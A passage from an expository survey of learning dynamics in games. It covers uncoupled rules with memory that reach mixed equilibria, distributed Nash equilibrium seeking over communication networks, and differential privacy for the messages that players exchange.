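which is the optimistic forecast. It looks exactly one round ahead. In Jordan's game that is too short, because with steps of 0.01 a forecast of half a unit of time covers 50 rounds. Larger steps don't rescue it, and the optimistic step moves away from the equilibrium at every step size.

### How memory gets round the theorem

Hart and Mas-Colell's argument relies on player 1 being unable to tell Jordan's game from a neighbouring one whose equilibrium is $(t, 0, 0)$. With memory, player 1 can tell them apart at that point by its record of past costs, and can respond differently. In the neighbouring game nobody moves, so player 1's costs stay constant. In Jordan's game, player 3 is not indifferent at $(t, 0, 0)$ and starts to move, player 2 reacts, and player 1's costs then change.

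Without memory, the eigenvalues sum to zero because each player's direct response to its own action is zero. That response is still zero with memory, but each memory $z$ adds an entry of $-\lambda$ to the diagonal. In Jordan's game the eigenvalues then sum to $-3\lambda$, so they can all have negative real parts.

Only some kinds of memory help players reach a mixed equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma mention a rule by Laraki and Mertikopoulos in which players add up their payoffs over time and then add up those running totals. Like its memoryless counterpart, this rule cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium.

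### A rule for every mixed equilibrium

Toonsi and Shamma asked how far this extends beyond Jordan's game. Near a completely mixed equilibrium, gradient play follows $\dot w = \mathcal{M}w$, where $w$ collects the players' deviations and $\mathcal{M}$ is the negative of the game Jacobian. Each player may add a correction to its own gradient, computed only from the history of its own costs, so it does not need to know any player's cost function, including its own.

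Control engineers have long studied a problem of the same form, called decentralised control, in which several controllers steer one system. Each controller has its own sensor and its own control input, and they cannot share readings. Here the system is the whole group's gradient play, and each player measures its own costs and uses its correction as its control input.

The corrections in the 2023 paper have two stages. A filter first removes anything constant: the player tracks $\dot v = p - v$ and keeps the difference $y = p - v$, which fades to zero once costs stop changing. A linear system then turns $y$ into a correction $u$:

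$$\dot\xi = E\xi + Fy, \qquad u = G\xi + Hy.$$

The matrices $E$, $F$, $G$ and $H$ define the player's rule, and $\xi$ is additional memory. The correction is zero when $y$ and $\xi$ are zero, so the game's equilibria remain resting points.

Separate controllers can't always stabilise a system, because there may be eigenvalues they can't move. Davison and Chang gave a test for this in 1990. For every division of the controllers into two groups, it checks whether the inputs of one group and the measurements of the other, together with the system itself, leave any unstable eigenvalue that the controllers can't move. Toonsi and Shamma showed that there is none if the equilibrium is isolated, meaning that $\mathcal{M}$ is invertible, because every joint deviation then changes some player's relative costs and each player can move its own mix in any direction. So for every isolated completely mixed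 equilibrium, some set of uncoupled rules with memory converges to it exponentially fast from nearby starting points.

The 2023 proof assumes that each player's cost is the sum of pairwise interactions with the other players. In a 2025 paper, revised in May 2026, Toonsi and Shamma removed this assumption and proved the theorem for all finite games. They also proved it for replicator dynamics, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average, and for groups in which some players use replicator dynamics and others use gradient play.

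In another version, a player needs to know only the payoff of the action it draws. It divides that payoff by the action's probability to get an estimate that is right on average, then feeds the estimate into its memory. With steps that shrink like $1/t$, play converges to the equilibrium with positive probability, though possibly less than one.

### One player with memory

In Jordan's game a single player can do the work while the other two follow plain gradient play. Its costs depend on $s_2$, and the others' reactions give

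$$\dot s_2 = -s_3, \qquad \ddot s_2 = -\dot s_3 = s_1.$$

Player 1's own lean comes back to it through the ring, as the second rate of change of its gradient. If it responds to $s_2 + b_1\dot s_2 + b_2\ddot s_2$, its action follows

$$\dot s_1 = -s_2 + b_1s_3 - b_2s_1.$$

The last term pulls player 1 back to its equilibrium mix. Plain gradient play has no such pull. The equilibrium is stable if $b_1b_2 > 1$. With only the first rate ($b_2 = 0$), player 1 can react to player 3, but the eigenvalues still sum to zero, so a lone player needs both rates.

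Toonsi and Shamma simulated a rule of this type. Player 1 applies the anticipatory rule with $\lambda = 50$ and $\gamma = 5$ to the filtered signal $y$ so that it responds to both rates, and the three players converge to even odds. Toonsi and Shamma also showed that a lone player can succeed in other games if every eigenvector of $\mathcal{M}$ whose eigenvalue has a nonnegative real part involves every player, and the matching eigenvector of the transposed matrix does too. Any single player can then detect and influence every motion that needs damping.

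### No rule works in every game

The matrices in the theorem depend on the game. Toonsi and Shamma also proved that, conversely, for any given set of linear higher-order gradient rules, there is a game with a unique, completely mixed equilibrium that the rules fail to reach.

The game can be Jordan's own with player 1's costs multiplied by a constant $\kappa > 0$. This leaves every player's preferences and the equilibrium unchanged. Suppose that a player's gradient grows like $e^{rt}$, where a complex $r$ describes a spiral. Its memory makes the player respond as if the gradient were $A(r)$ times as large. For the anticipatory rule,

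$$A(r) = 1 + \frac{\gamma\lambda r}{r + \lambda}.$$

Following such a motion once round the ring gives

$$r^3 = -\kappa A_1(r)A_2(r)A_3(r).$$

If $\kappa$ is very small, play near equilibrium is so slow that the memories register almost no change. Every $A$ is then close to 1 and $r^3 \approx -\kappa$, as in plain gradient play with weak incentives. If $\kappa$ is very large, play is so fast that each $A$ is near its upper limit ($1 + \gamma\lambda$ for the anticipatory rule), and $r^3$ is again roughly a negative constant. In both cases two of the three cube roots have positive real parts, so play spirals outwards.

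In their simulation, all three players used a rule equivalent to the anticipatory one with $\lambda = 5$ and $\gamma = 1$. It converges when $\kappa = 1$ but not when $\kappa = 0.1$ or $\kappa = 5$. If player 1 counted its costs in cents instead of dollars, the same rule would drive the players away from equilibrium.

This result applies to linear rules, and a player might get around it by first rescaling its costs to a standard scale. The 2025 paper rules out that kind of workaround for smooth rules in general, as long as their memory has a unique resting state at the equilibrium of each nearby game. It constructs pairs of four-player games in which every player has the same payoff table in both games and only the opponents differ.

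In a small example, four players each choose heads or tails. Players 1, 2 and 3 each want to differ from their opponent, and player 4 wants to match. In the first game they form a ring, in which 1 faces 2, 2 faces 3, 3 faces 4 and 4 faces 1. In the second they form pairs, with 1 against 4 and 2 against 3. Both games have an equilibrium in which every player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

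Player 1 responds to its costs in the same way whichever player causes them. The matrix that governs play and memory near equilibrium is therefore the same in both games, except that the columns for the actions of players 2 and 4 are swapped. Swapping two columns reverses the sign of the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the sign of their product depends only on how many there are, and that number is the same in both games. So the rule can be stable in at most one of them. For instance, anticipation with $\lambda = 50$ and $\gamma = 1$ stabilises even odds in the ring, so it cannot do so in the pairs.

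### Memory that is unstable on its own

That rule fails for the pairs because players 2 and 3 want to differ from each other. Their even-odds equilibrium is a saddle, like that of the two friends choosing between cafés. According to the 2023 theorem, some rule with memory does converge to such an equilibrium, but it has an unusual defect.

If both friends lean towards the first café, each one's lean makes the other's grow. Let $m$ be the strength of this effect. A motion that grows like $e^{rt}$ must satisfy

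$$r^2 = m^2A_1(r)A_2(r).$$

At $r = 0$ the left side is zero and the right side is $m^2$, because the corrections vanish when costs are constant. For very large $r$ the left side is larger, because the $A$'s are bounded. If both $A$'s are continuous in between, the two sides must be equal at some positive $r$, so the players can drift away from the equilibrium at that rate.

The only way to avoid this is for $A(r)$ to be discontinuous. $A(r)$ becomes infinite at a positive $r$ only if the player's memory would grow at that rate with no input. Control theorists call a system strongly stabilisable if a controller that is stable on its own can stabilise it. A 1974 criterion by Youla, Bongiorno and Lu shows that the friends' mixed equilibrium is not strongly stabilisable, and neither is the mixed equilibrium of any two-player, two-action game where $k_1k_2 > 0$.

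In their simulation of such a coordination game, Toonsi and Shamma gave player 1 a memory that grows at rate 0.5 on its own and player 2 an ordinary anticipatory one. Together the players reached the mixed equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma then disconnected player 1 from player 2 and fed it constant payoffs under which the second action was always better. Player 1's memory grew without limit, and it ended up always choosing the first action, which was the worse one.

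The 2025 paper turns this into a requirement for reasonable learning, the asymptotic best response property. If a player's costs converge to constants, its expected cost must approach the lowest of them. When the constants are all equal, any behavior satisfies the property. Gradient play and replicator dynamics have the property, and adding linear memory to a rule that has it preserves it if the memory is stable on its own and the correction vanishes at constant costs.

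Requiring the memory to be stable is only a small restriction in competitive games. Near an isolated completely mixed equilibrium of a network zero-sum game, all eigenvalues of gradient play are imaginary, and Toonsi and Shamma showed that stable memory can then stabilise the equilibrium. In games with two players and two actions, the mixed equilibria that stable memory can't reach occur only alongside pure ones, which gradient play already reaches. In 2023 they left open whether a game whose only equilibrium is mixed could also require unstable memory.

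With more actions, the distinction is less clear. They give a coordination game with three actions per player and seven equilibria, where the eigenvalues at the completely mixed equilibrium are $\pm 1.17 \pm 0.20i$. The small imaginary part lets ordinary anticipation work, but by the condition above $\gamma$ must lie between about 0.83 and 0.85, and play converges only from nearby starting points. Stable memory also keeps the game's strict equilibria, where each player has a single best action, attractive, so where the players end up depends on where they start.

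### Choosing a rule without knowing the game

The obvious objection to the positive theorem is that the players can't use it, because whether a given set of matrices works depends on $\mathcal{M}$, which contains everyone's costs. Each rule is uncoupled as it runs, but whoever chose it had to know the game. A rule that works only in one known game proves little, since players in Jordan's game could reach equilibrium by always moving toward playing each action with probability 1/2.

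Toonsi and Shamma answer that their rules also work in nearby games. If a set of rules is stable at an equilibrium, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that it stays stable when every payoff changes by less than $\delta$. The equilibrium usually shifts, and the players find the new one, which the rule that always heads for even odds can't do. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no memoryless rule works throughout any neighbourhood of Jordan's game. Toonsi and Shamma's rules do work throughout a small enough neighbourhood, but only from starting points near the equilibrium.

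The theorem doesn't give the size of $\delta$. In the 2023 simulations, the lone player with $\lambda = 50$ and $\gamma = 5$ still led play to equilibrium after random changes to the payoff tables, whose entries are 0 and 1. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.3 in one game and 0.5 in another. These changes are large compared with the payoffs, but the evidence comes from two examples, chosen to avoid games with pure equilibria.

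They also raised each player's payoff for matching from 0 to some $\delta_i$ below 1, which leaves even odds as the equilibrium. Play converged when the $\delta_i$ were 0.39, 0.14 and 0.14, but failed to converge when they were 0.88, 0.43 and 0.75. This is the scaling problem again, because player $i$ now gains only $1 - \delta_i$ by differing. The three factors multiply around the ring, and their product acts like $\kappa$. For this rule, the equation for $r$ gives convergence when the product is between about 0.25 and 8. The product is 0.45 in the first case and 0.016 in the second.

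A designer who knows the game roughly can choose a rule that tolerates the remaining error, but players who know nothing about each other can't tell whether their rule suits the game. Toonsi and Shamma acknowledge that the theorem doesn't tell players how to construct the matrices, and they present it neither as a model of how people learn nor as a recommended algorithm. By contrast, Hart and Mas-Colell's players, who recall two rounds, can use the same random search in every game with a pure equilibrium, but the search is slow.

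A player can also use memory to work out which game it is in. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* studies players whose strategies are quantum states. Bob has one state that is always best for him, and Alice's best reply is its mirror image. No physical device can produce that mirror image from an unknown state, so Alice cannot find her best reply just by reacting to the copies of Bob's state that she receives. The paper proves that, in a family of four such games, no memoryless rule for Alice always converges.

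If Alice knows that Bob's state is one of $L$ possibilities, she needs only about $\log_2 L$ bits of memory to learn which one it is. She stores a guess, plays the reply to it, and tests the guess on each new copy of the state. A correct guess always passes, and a wrong one fails with at least some fixed probability per round, so she eventually settles on the correct guess. If Bob's state can be any pure state of a single qubit, the simplest quantum system, no finite memory is enough for every possible state.

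## Learning over a network without seeing every player (2011 onwards)

Toonsi and Shamma's players don't know one another's cost functions, but each observes its own costs during play. In many networks, a player can't observe even its own costs. Suppose three firms share the Cournot market, so that each makes 3 units at equilibrium. They settle their plans before the market opens, so they have no price to observe. Firm 2 exchanges messages with firms 1 and 3, which have no contact with each other. Firm 1's gradient is $2q_1 + q_2 + q_3 - 12$, but firm 1 can't learn $q_3$ directly.

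Control theorists took up this setting, partial-decision information, in the early 2010s. Most of their methods have three steps:

1. Each player keeps a list of everyone's actions. Its own entry is its actual action, and the other entries are estimates.
2. In each round it sends the list to its neighbours and replaces it with a weighted average of its own list and theirs.
3. It takes a gradient step on its own entry only, using its list in place of the true actions.

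Let $x_{(i)}$ be player $i$'s list and $x_{(i)l}$ its entry for player $l$. In the version that Tatarenko and Nedić (2019) analysed in *Geometric Convergence of Distributed Gradient Play in Games with Unconstrained Action Sets*, the update is

$$x_{(i)l} \leftarrow \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_{(j)l} \;\; (l \ne i), \qquad x_{(i)i} \leftarrow \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_{(j)i} - \alpha\nabla_i J_i(x_{(i)}).$$

If the lists are the rows of a matrix $X$, the update is $X \leftarrow WX - \alpha D(X)$, where $D(X)$ is a diagonal matrix of the players' gradients. The mixing matrix $W$ holds the weights $w_{ij}$, which are zero for players who don't communicate. Each row and column of $W$ sums to one.

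### One round for three firms

For the three firms in a line, a suitable choice is

$$W = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If every firm starts at the equilibrium output of 3 but estimates its rivals' outputs as zero, each computes a gradient of $2 \times 3 - 12 = -6$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each firm then adds 0.6 to its own entry after averaging.

| | Starting list | After averaging | After the gradient step |
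|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2.6, 1, 0) |
| Firm 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1.6, 1) |
| Firm 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2.6) |

Firm 3 has begun to learn about firm 2, and after one more round it will begin to learn about firm 1. The averaging also changes the firms' actual outputs. Firm 2 cuts its output from 3 to 1.6, mostly because its neighbours believed it made nothing.

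The firms still end up at the equilibrium. Averaging doesn't change the mean of the three lists' entries for firm 1, because the columns of $W$ sum to one. Only firm 1's gradient step moves that mean, by a third of the step. So if the lists stop changing, firm 1's gradient must be zero, and the same applies to the other firms. Averaging alone then leaves the lists unchanged, and on a connected network this is possible only if they are all equal. When the lists are equal and every gradient is zero, the firms are at an equilibrium.

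Convergence is slower than when the firms see each other's outputs. Only one list in three receives each gradient step, so the mean of the lists follows gradient play with a step a third as large, and disagreement between the lists slows it further. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the most persistent error shrinks by 2.2% per round and takes 31 rounds to halve. When the firms see each other's outputs, it shrinks by 10% per round and takes 7 rounds to halve.

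### When only a total matters

A firm in this market doesn't need to know who makes what, because its gradient depends only on its own output and the total. Games with this structure are aggregative games. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2016), in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*, let each player track a single estimate $v_i$ of the average action, starting from its own action. In each round, with $n$ players, it computes

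$$\hat v_i = \sum_j w_{ij}v_j, \qquad q_i' = \Pi\left[q_i - \alpha F_i(q_i, n\hat v_i)\right], \qquad v_i' = \hat v_i + q_i' - q_i,$$

where $F_i$ is its gradient as a function of its own action and the total. The last step adds the player's own change to its estimate. As a result, the estimates always average to the true average, even while each of them is wrong.

Suppose the firms start at $(6, 0, 0)$. After mixing, their estimates of the average are 4, 2 and 0. The total is 6, but firm 1 believes it is 12 and firm 3 believes it is 0. Their gradients are 6, $-6$ and $-12$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ they move to 5.4, 0.6 and 1.2, and their estimates become 3.4, 2.6 and 1.2. The outputs and the estimates both average 2.4.

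Koshal and colleagues proved convergence to the equilibrium in strictly monotone games with bounded action sets. The network may change from round to round, as long as the links used in any $Q$ consecutive rounds together connect all the players. Their proof treats the players' disagreement as an error in the gradient. Old disagreement fades geometrically, and each round adds new disagreement in proportion to the step size. If the steps shrink so that their squares have a finite sum, the total effect of these errors is finite and the usual convergence argument still holds.

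They also gave a gossip version, which needs no common clock. A player wakes at a random time and contacts one neighbour. The two average their estimates and take gradient steps, while everyone else does nothing. Each player sets its step size from how many times it has updated, so the players needn't agree on one.

### From gossip to fixed steps

Salehisadaghiani and Pavel (2016), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking By Gossip in Games on Graphs*, extended gossip to games where a player's cost may depend on any subset of the others. Players exchange only the actions that affect their costs. With shrinking step sizes, play converges to an equilibrium with probability 1, at a speed that depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the average communication matrix.

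Shrinking steps make progress very slow in later rounds, but a gossip method with a fixed step $\alpha$ only gets within a distance of order $\alpha$ of the equilibrium. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2016) adapts a method from optimisation to speed up convergence, treating agreement between players as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. It reaches the equilibrium with a fixed step, but the proven rate is only slightly better than $1/k$ after $k$ rounds.

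Tatarenko, Shi and Nedić (2018), in *Geometric Convergence of Gradient Play Algorithms for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, obtained a geometric rate, as in ordinary gradient play. They combined the disagreement and the gradients into one "augmented" mapping, $(I - W)X + \Lambda D(X)$, where $\Lambda$ holds the players' step sizes, and ran gradient play on this mapping. Their result requires a strongly monotone game with Lipschitz gradients and a connected network with two-way messages and symmetric weights. They also accelerated the method with momentum, but the proof for that version needs the augmented mapping to be strongly monotone everywhere, which holds only when the number of players and the constants of the game satisfy a restrictive relation.

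A year later, Tatarenko and Nedić showed that the plain update $X \leftarrow WX - \alpha D(X)$ also converges geometrically, and faster than the earlier method. The plain update has one parameter to set, and $W$ need not be symmetric. Their theorem assumes that actions can be any real numbers.

The theorem's limit on the step size is much stricter than necessary. For the three firms it allows only $\alpha < 0.0009$, whereas the eigenvalues of the update show that play converges for any $\alpha$ below about 0.56. With a step size within the theorem's limit, the slowest-shrinking part of the error would take more than 2,000 rounds to halve. Computing the limit requires knowing the whole game, as in ordinary gradient play, and also how well the network mixes.

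Players who estimate their gradients from stored data face another source of error. *Random Reshuffling-Based Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) studies players who go through their data in a new random order on each pass. Their actions drift within a pass, which adds to the disagreement between their lists, so the analysis has to bound the drift and the disagreement together.

### Why estimates can undo convergence

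The game's strong monotonicity does not carry over to the lists. Suppose firm 1 raises its output by 1 while its estimate of firm 2's output falls by 3. Firm 1's gradient changes by $2 - 3 = -1$, which, multiplied by the change in its output, contributes $-1$ to the monotonicity sum. If firm 2's actual output had fallen by 3, firm 2's gradient would have changed by $-6 + 1 = -5$, contributing $(-5)(-3) = 15$. But an estimate has no gradient, so nothing offsets the $-1$.

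Bianchi proved that when the gradients are continuous, the extended game gradient, in which each player uses its own list, is monotone only if no player's gradient depends on the others' actions. In that case the players have no reason to exchange messages.

The result weakens one of the early theorems considerably. Gadjov and Pavel (2017), in *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks*, studied the continuous-time method

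$$\dot x_{(i)} = -\left(0, \dots, \nabla_i J_i(x_{(i)}), \dots, 0\right) - \sum_{j \text{ next to } i}\left(x_{(i)} - x_{(j)}\right).$$

They used passivity, an idea from control theory. A passive system can't put out more energy than it has stored or received, and two passive systems in a feedback loop form another passive system. Here the two systems are the players' gradient steps and the averaging over the network. Their first theorem gives convergence over any connected network, but it assumes that the extended gradient is monotone, which by Bianchi's result excludes essentially every game of interest.

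Their second theorem avoids that assumption. It needs a strongly monotone game and a constant $\theta$ that bounds how fast the game gradient and the extended gradient change. Split the lists into their common average, at distance $d$ from equilibrium, and their disagreement, of size $s$. Half the squared distance to equilibrium then changes at a rate of at most

$$-\mu d^2 + 2\theta ds - (\lambda_2 - \theta)s^2.$$

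The first term is the game's own pull and the last is the pull of the averaging, and the middle one is the harm that wrong estimates can do. The whole is negative whenever $d$ and $s$ are not both zero if

$$\lambda_2 > \frac{\theta^2}{\mu} + \theta.$$

The number $\lambda_2$ measures how well the network connects the players. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, the matrix with each player's number of neighbours on the diagonal and $-1$ for each link. For three players, $\lambda_2$ is 1 if they are linked in a line and 3 if each is linked to the other two.

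Some condition of this kind is necessary. Take two players with costs $\tfrac12x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12x_2^2 - 4x_1x_2$. The game is strongly monotone with $\mu = 1$, and if the players see each other's actions, they spiral into the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ at the rate $e^{-t}$. If they keep lists and exchange them over one ordinary link, they spiral outwards at the rate $e^{0.15t}$. Each responds to where the other was a moment ago, and in a game with this much rotation, that delay turns the inward spiral outwards. Giving the averaging term a weight above about 2.9 restores convergence. The theorem's condition, a weight of about 10.6, is sufficient but not tight.

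The Cournot market is not at risk, because its Jacobian is symmetric and nothing rotates. There the continuous-time method converges over every connected network.

In discrete time, players can get the same effect by taking smaller steps, so that their actions change less between rounds of averaging. Suppose the two players in the rotating game average their lists with equal weights. With a step of 0.1, players who see each other would move 1.5% closer to equilibrium per round, but players with lists move 0.35% further away. With a step of 0.05, players with lists move about 1% closer per round.

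Bianchi's thesis explains why this always works in strongly monotone games with Lipschitz gradients. For a small enough step, the averaging and gradient terms together are strongly monotone when all the lists agree at one of the two points compared. The lists agree at the equilibrium, so the contraction proof still applies. Gadjov and Pavel offered another remedy: update the estimates much faster than the actions, which in practice means many rounds of messages for every gradient step.

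### One-way and changing links

So far, messages have travelled both ways along every link, but a radio with a strong transmitter may reach a weaker one that can't reply. Each player can easily choose weights that sum to one for the messages it receives. Making the weights that others place on its messages also sum to one takes coordination, which is hard to arrange when links are one-way or keep changing.

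Without the second property, some players influence the averages more than others. The lists then behave roughly as if each player had its own step size, proportional to its influence. For fixed one-way networks, Bianchi gave a method in which players correct for this using each player's influence, which they either know or compute as they go. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nedić (2022), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Time-Varying Directed Communication Networks*, removed the correction. In their method, players choose their own incoming weights and need no knowledge of the network, which may change every round as long as there is always a route from any player to any other. The proof requires strong monotonicity, Lipschitz gradients and small enough steps.

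Nguyen, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Nash equilibrium seeking over digraphs with row-stochastic matrices and network-independent step-sizes*, replaced monotonicity with a different condition, diagonal dominance. Let $\mu_i$ be the strong convexity constant of player $i$'s cost in its own action, and let $\ell_{ij}$ bound how fast its gradient changes with player $j$'s action. The condition is

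$$\mu_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i}\ell_{ij} \quad \text{for every player } i,$$

so each player's own action affects its gradient at least as much as all the others' actions combined. Each player can check its own inequality without knowing anyone else's costs.

The players average their lists, take a projected gradient step from the averaged list, and then move only part of the way to the result. The proof tracks the largest error anywhere in any list:

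- Averaging can't increase it, because a weighted average of errors is never larger than the largest of them. This holds for any incoming weights that sum to one.
- After a gradient step with size $\alpha_i$, player $i$'s error is at most $1 - \alpha_i\mu_i + \alpha_i\sum_{j\ne i}\ell_{ij}$ times the largest error. By diagonal dominance, this factor is at most 1.

The errors therefore never grow, and a classical theorem on averaged maps guarantees convergence if each update moves only part of the way. The step size only has to satisfy $\alpha_i < 1/\ell_{ii}$, where $\ell_{ii}$ bounds how fast player $i$'s gradient changes with its own action. This bound on the step size doesn't depend on the network or the other players. For the three firms it is 0.5, compared with 0.0009 from the theorem for strongly monotone games.

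Diagonal dominance and monotonicity overlap, but neither implies the other. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a game with Jacobian

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -9 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is diagonally dominant but not monotone, one of several kinds of non-monotone game in which gradient methods still converge. In the Cournot market, $\mu_i = 2$ and each rival contributes 1. Three firms just meet the condition and four don't, although the market is strongly monotone with any number of firms. The condition suits games where each player's own choice matters most, such as controlling the power of signals that interfere weakly.

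### Shared limits

When a shared limit makes one player's allowed actions depend on what the others do, an equilibrium is called a generalised Nash equilibrium. Suppose the three firms ship through a pipeline that carries 6 units. As in the two-firm version, there are many equilibria. Most methods are designed to find the variational equilibrium, where extra capacity is worth the same to every player. In this example, each firm ships 2 units, and one more unit of capacity is worth 4 to each.

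Players can find it by treating that value as a price. Each firm adds the price times its shipments to its cost, and the price rises when the pipeline is overfull. Since no firm sees the total, each keeps its own copy of the price and compares it with its neighbours' copies. A firm needs to know only its own shipments and a nominal share of the capacity, say 2 units. Firms also exchange a second variable, which lets them pass spare capacity along the network.

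Such methods satisfy the limit when they converge but not before. If the firms start at zero with a price of zero, the price can't rise until the total exceeds 6, so the pipeline overflows before the price has any effect. This could be dangerous if the limit is, say, a minimum distance between vehicles.

*Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions* sets the price differently. At each moment, the players choose prices that keep the use of the shared resource from growing faster than a constant $\gamma$ times the remaining capacity. With $\gamma = 1$ and the firms starting at zero, total shipments follow $6(1 - e^{-t})$, which approaches the limit of 6 without exceeding it, and the price falls from 10 to 4. The method converges to the variational equilibrium in strongly monotone games with linear shared limits and Lipschitz gradients. It covers both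 players who see everyone's actions and players who rely on estimates of them.

The guarantee holds in continuous time and only if play starts within the limits. Each player's price also depends on its neighbours' prices at the same instant, so players in a digital version would probably have to exchange messages several times per step.

### Players who are stubborn or hard to steer

The averaging step assumes that players accept what their neighbours tell them. In *On the Role of Stubbornness in Nash Equilibrium Problems*, Franci, Fabiani and Zino (2026) let each player discount the messages by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor can depend on the player's current beliefs, so a player might hold extreme beliefs more firmly than moderate ones. They proved that play still converges to the equilibrium in strictly monotone games with bounded actions if the network is connected with two-way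 links, the factors stay above some $\sigma > 0$, and the gradient steps shrink over time. A variant with an extra averaging step also covers some games with several equilibria.

Stubbornness can greatly slow agreement. If $D$ is the largest number of links separating any two players and $\kappa$ is the step size of the averaging, then every $D$ rounds the range of the estimates shrinks to at most $1 - 2(\kappa\sigma)^D$ times its previous value. For the three firms with $\kappa = 0.2$, halving the range takes up to about 70 rounds with $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 1,700 with $\sigma = 0.1$.

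With $\sigma = 0$ the result fails. Suppose firm 3 always assumes that its rivals make nothing, and so makes 6 units. Firm 2 averages firm 1's true output with firm 3's estimate of zero, so its own estimate of firm 1's output is half the true value. The firms settle at about 1.7, 2.6 and 6. Firm 3 earns 10.3, more than the 9 it would earn at equilibrium, while firm 1 earns 2.9. So a player may gain by ignoring its neighbours' estimates, and its error also distorts theirs.

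A second assumption is that players can move directly to whatever action they choose. A drone can only adjust its motors, and its position then depends on its mass, its mechanics and the wind. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers players who don't know their own equations of motion. Each player computes its gradient from its list of estimates and uses a controller that treats the gradient as an error to be driven to zero. Another component cancels disturbances when the player knows their pattern in advance, even if it doesn't know their size.

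One method is to design the controllers from noisy recordings of the players' inputs and movements by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem. If the program has a solution, play converges to the equilibrium. Costs must be quadratic, and any limits on actions must be equations, such as a fixed total. The method was tested in simulations of drone networks and formations.

### Memory, messages and speed

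Keeping full lists takes a lot of storage and communication. With 100 firms in a line, each firm stores 100 numbers, and together they send 19,800 numbers across the 99 links every round. In an aggregative game, tracking only the average cuts the numbers sent per round to 198. Full lists also reveal what every player is doing to players who may have no need to know.

If each player's cost depends on only a few others, most of the entries a player estimates are unnecessary. Bianchi developed a framework for deciding who should estimate what, so that players store and send only the entries that they need or must pass on to others. The convergence proofs carry over almost unchanged.

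The shape of the network can matter more than the number of players. When firms are connected in a line, with weights of one third on each link, halving the slowest-fading disagreement takes two rounds for three firms, 21 for ten and about 2,100 for a hundred. If all hundred firms could message each other directly, one round of equal averaging would remove the disagreement, but that round would take 9,900 messages.

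Players can exchange fewer messages by computing more between them. In Bianchi's method, players average their lists and then minimise their own cost plus a penalty for moving far, instead of taking a single gradient step. This method tolerates larger steps, and in his simulations it needed far fewer rounds than gradient methods and less total computation, even though each round involves a small optimisation problem.

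## What exchanged messages reveal, and how noise hides it (2020s)

Players who can't see each other's actions need messages to compute their gradients, and those messages can reveal their costs. In the two-firm market, firm 2 worked out firm 1's production cost by watching its output. Over a network, a neighbour can do the same from the messages, without seeing any output.

### Recovering a gradient from messages

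The three firms in a line each track average output with a step of 0.1, starting from outputs of 6, 0 and 0. Firm 1 now has a secret production cost of 1 per unit.

1. Firm 1 sends its estimate, 6, and firm 2 sends 0. As before, firm 1's weighted average of the two is 4. Firm 2 knows both messages and the weights, so it can compute the 4 too.
2. Firm 1 takes the total to be 12, so its gradient is $6 + 12 - 12 + 1 = 7$. It cuts its output by 0.7 and lowers its estimate by the same amount, to 3.3.
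3. In the next round firm 1 sends 3.3. Firm 2 subtracts 4, divides by $-0.1$ and gets 7. With free production the gradient would have been 6, so the secret cost is 1.

In general, $v_i' - \sum_j w_{ij}v_j = -\alpha F_i$, and everything on the left comes from messages and public weights. This also holds when players exchange full lists. Firm 2 can compute the left side for firm 1 because it is firm 1's only neighbour. Firm 1 can't directly do the same for firm 2, since it doesn't see firm 3's messages, but an eavesdropper on every link can do it for every firm. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the form of a firm's cost still learns its gradient at one more point each round.

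In *Differentially-private Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games with Guaranteed Convergence*, Wang and Nedić (2024) give two reasons to keep players' information private. Cournot competitors can gain an advantage from knowing each other's costs, and in routing games the California Privacy Rights Act forbids disclosing where drivers were and when.

### What it means to hide a cost function

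Differential privacy is a standard from database research. A procedure meets it if changing one person's data barely changes the probability of anything an observer might see. Here the data are the players' cost functions and the observer sees messages. Call two games adjacent if they differ only in one player's cost function. A method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any adjacent games $G$ and $G'$ and any set $O$ of possible message records,

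$$P(\text{messages in } O \mid G) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{messages in } O \mid G') + \delta.$$

Suppose an eavesdropper thinks two cost functions equally likely. If $\delta = 0$, the messages can raise the eavesdropper's confidence in either one to at most $e^\varepsilon/(1 + e^\varepsilon)$, which is 52% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99% for $\varepsilon = 5$. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the eavesdropper's chance of guessing correctly is at most $(1 + \delta)/2$, so $\delta = 1$ offers no protection.

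Ye, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially private Nash equilibrium seeking for networked aggregative games*, applied this definition to aggregative games without a central coordinator. Their eavesdropper sees every message and knows the mixing weights, the starting actions, the step sizes, the noise distribution and all the other players' cost functions.

### Noise and what it costs

In their method, each player adds random noise to its estimate before sending it. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to $e^{-|w|/\theta}$, where the scale $\theta$ is also the average size of the noise. If changing a player's cost shifts its message by $\Delta$, the density of any given message changes by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\theta}$. In the example, changing firm 1's production cost from 0 to 1 moves its second message from 3.4 to 3.3, so noise of scale 1 would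 limit the leak from that message to $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

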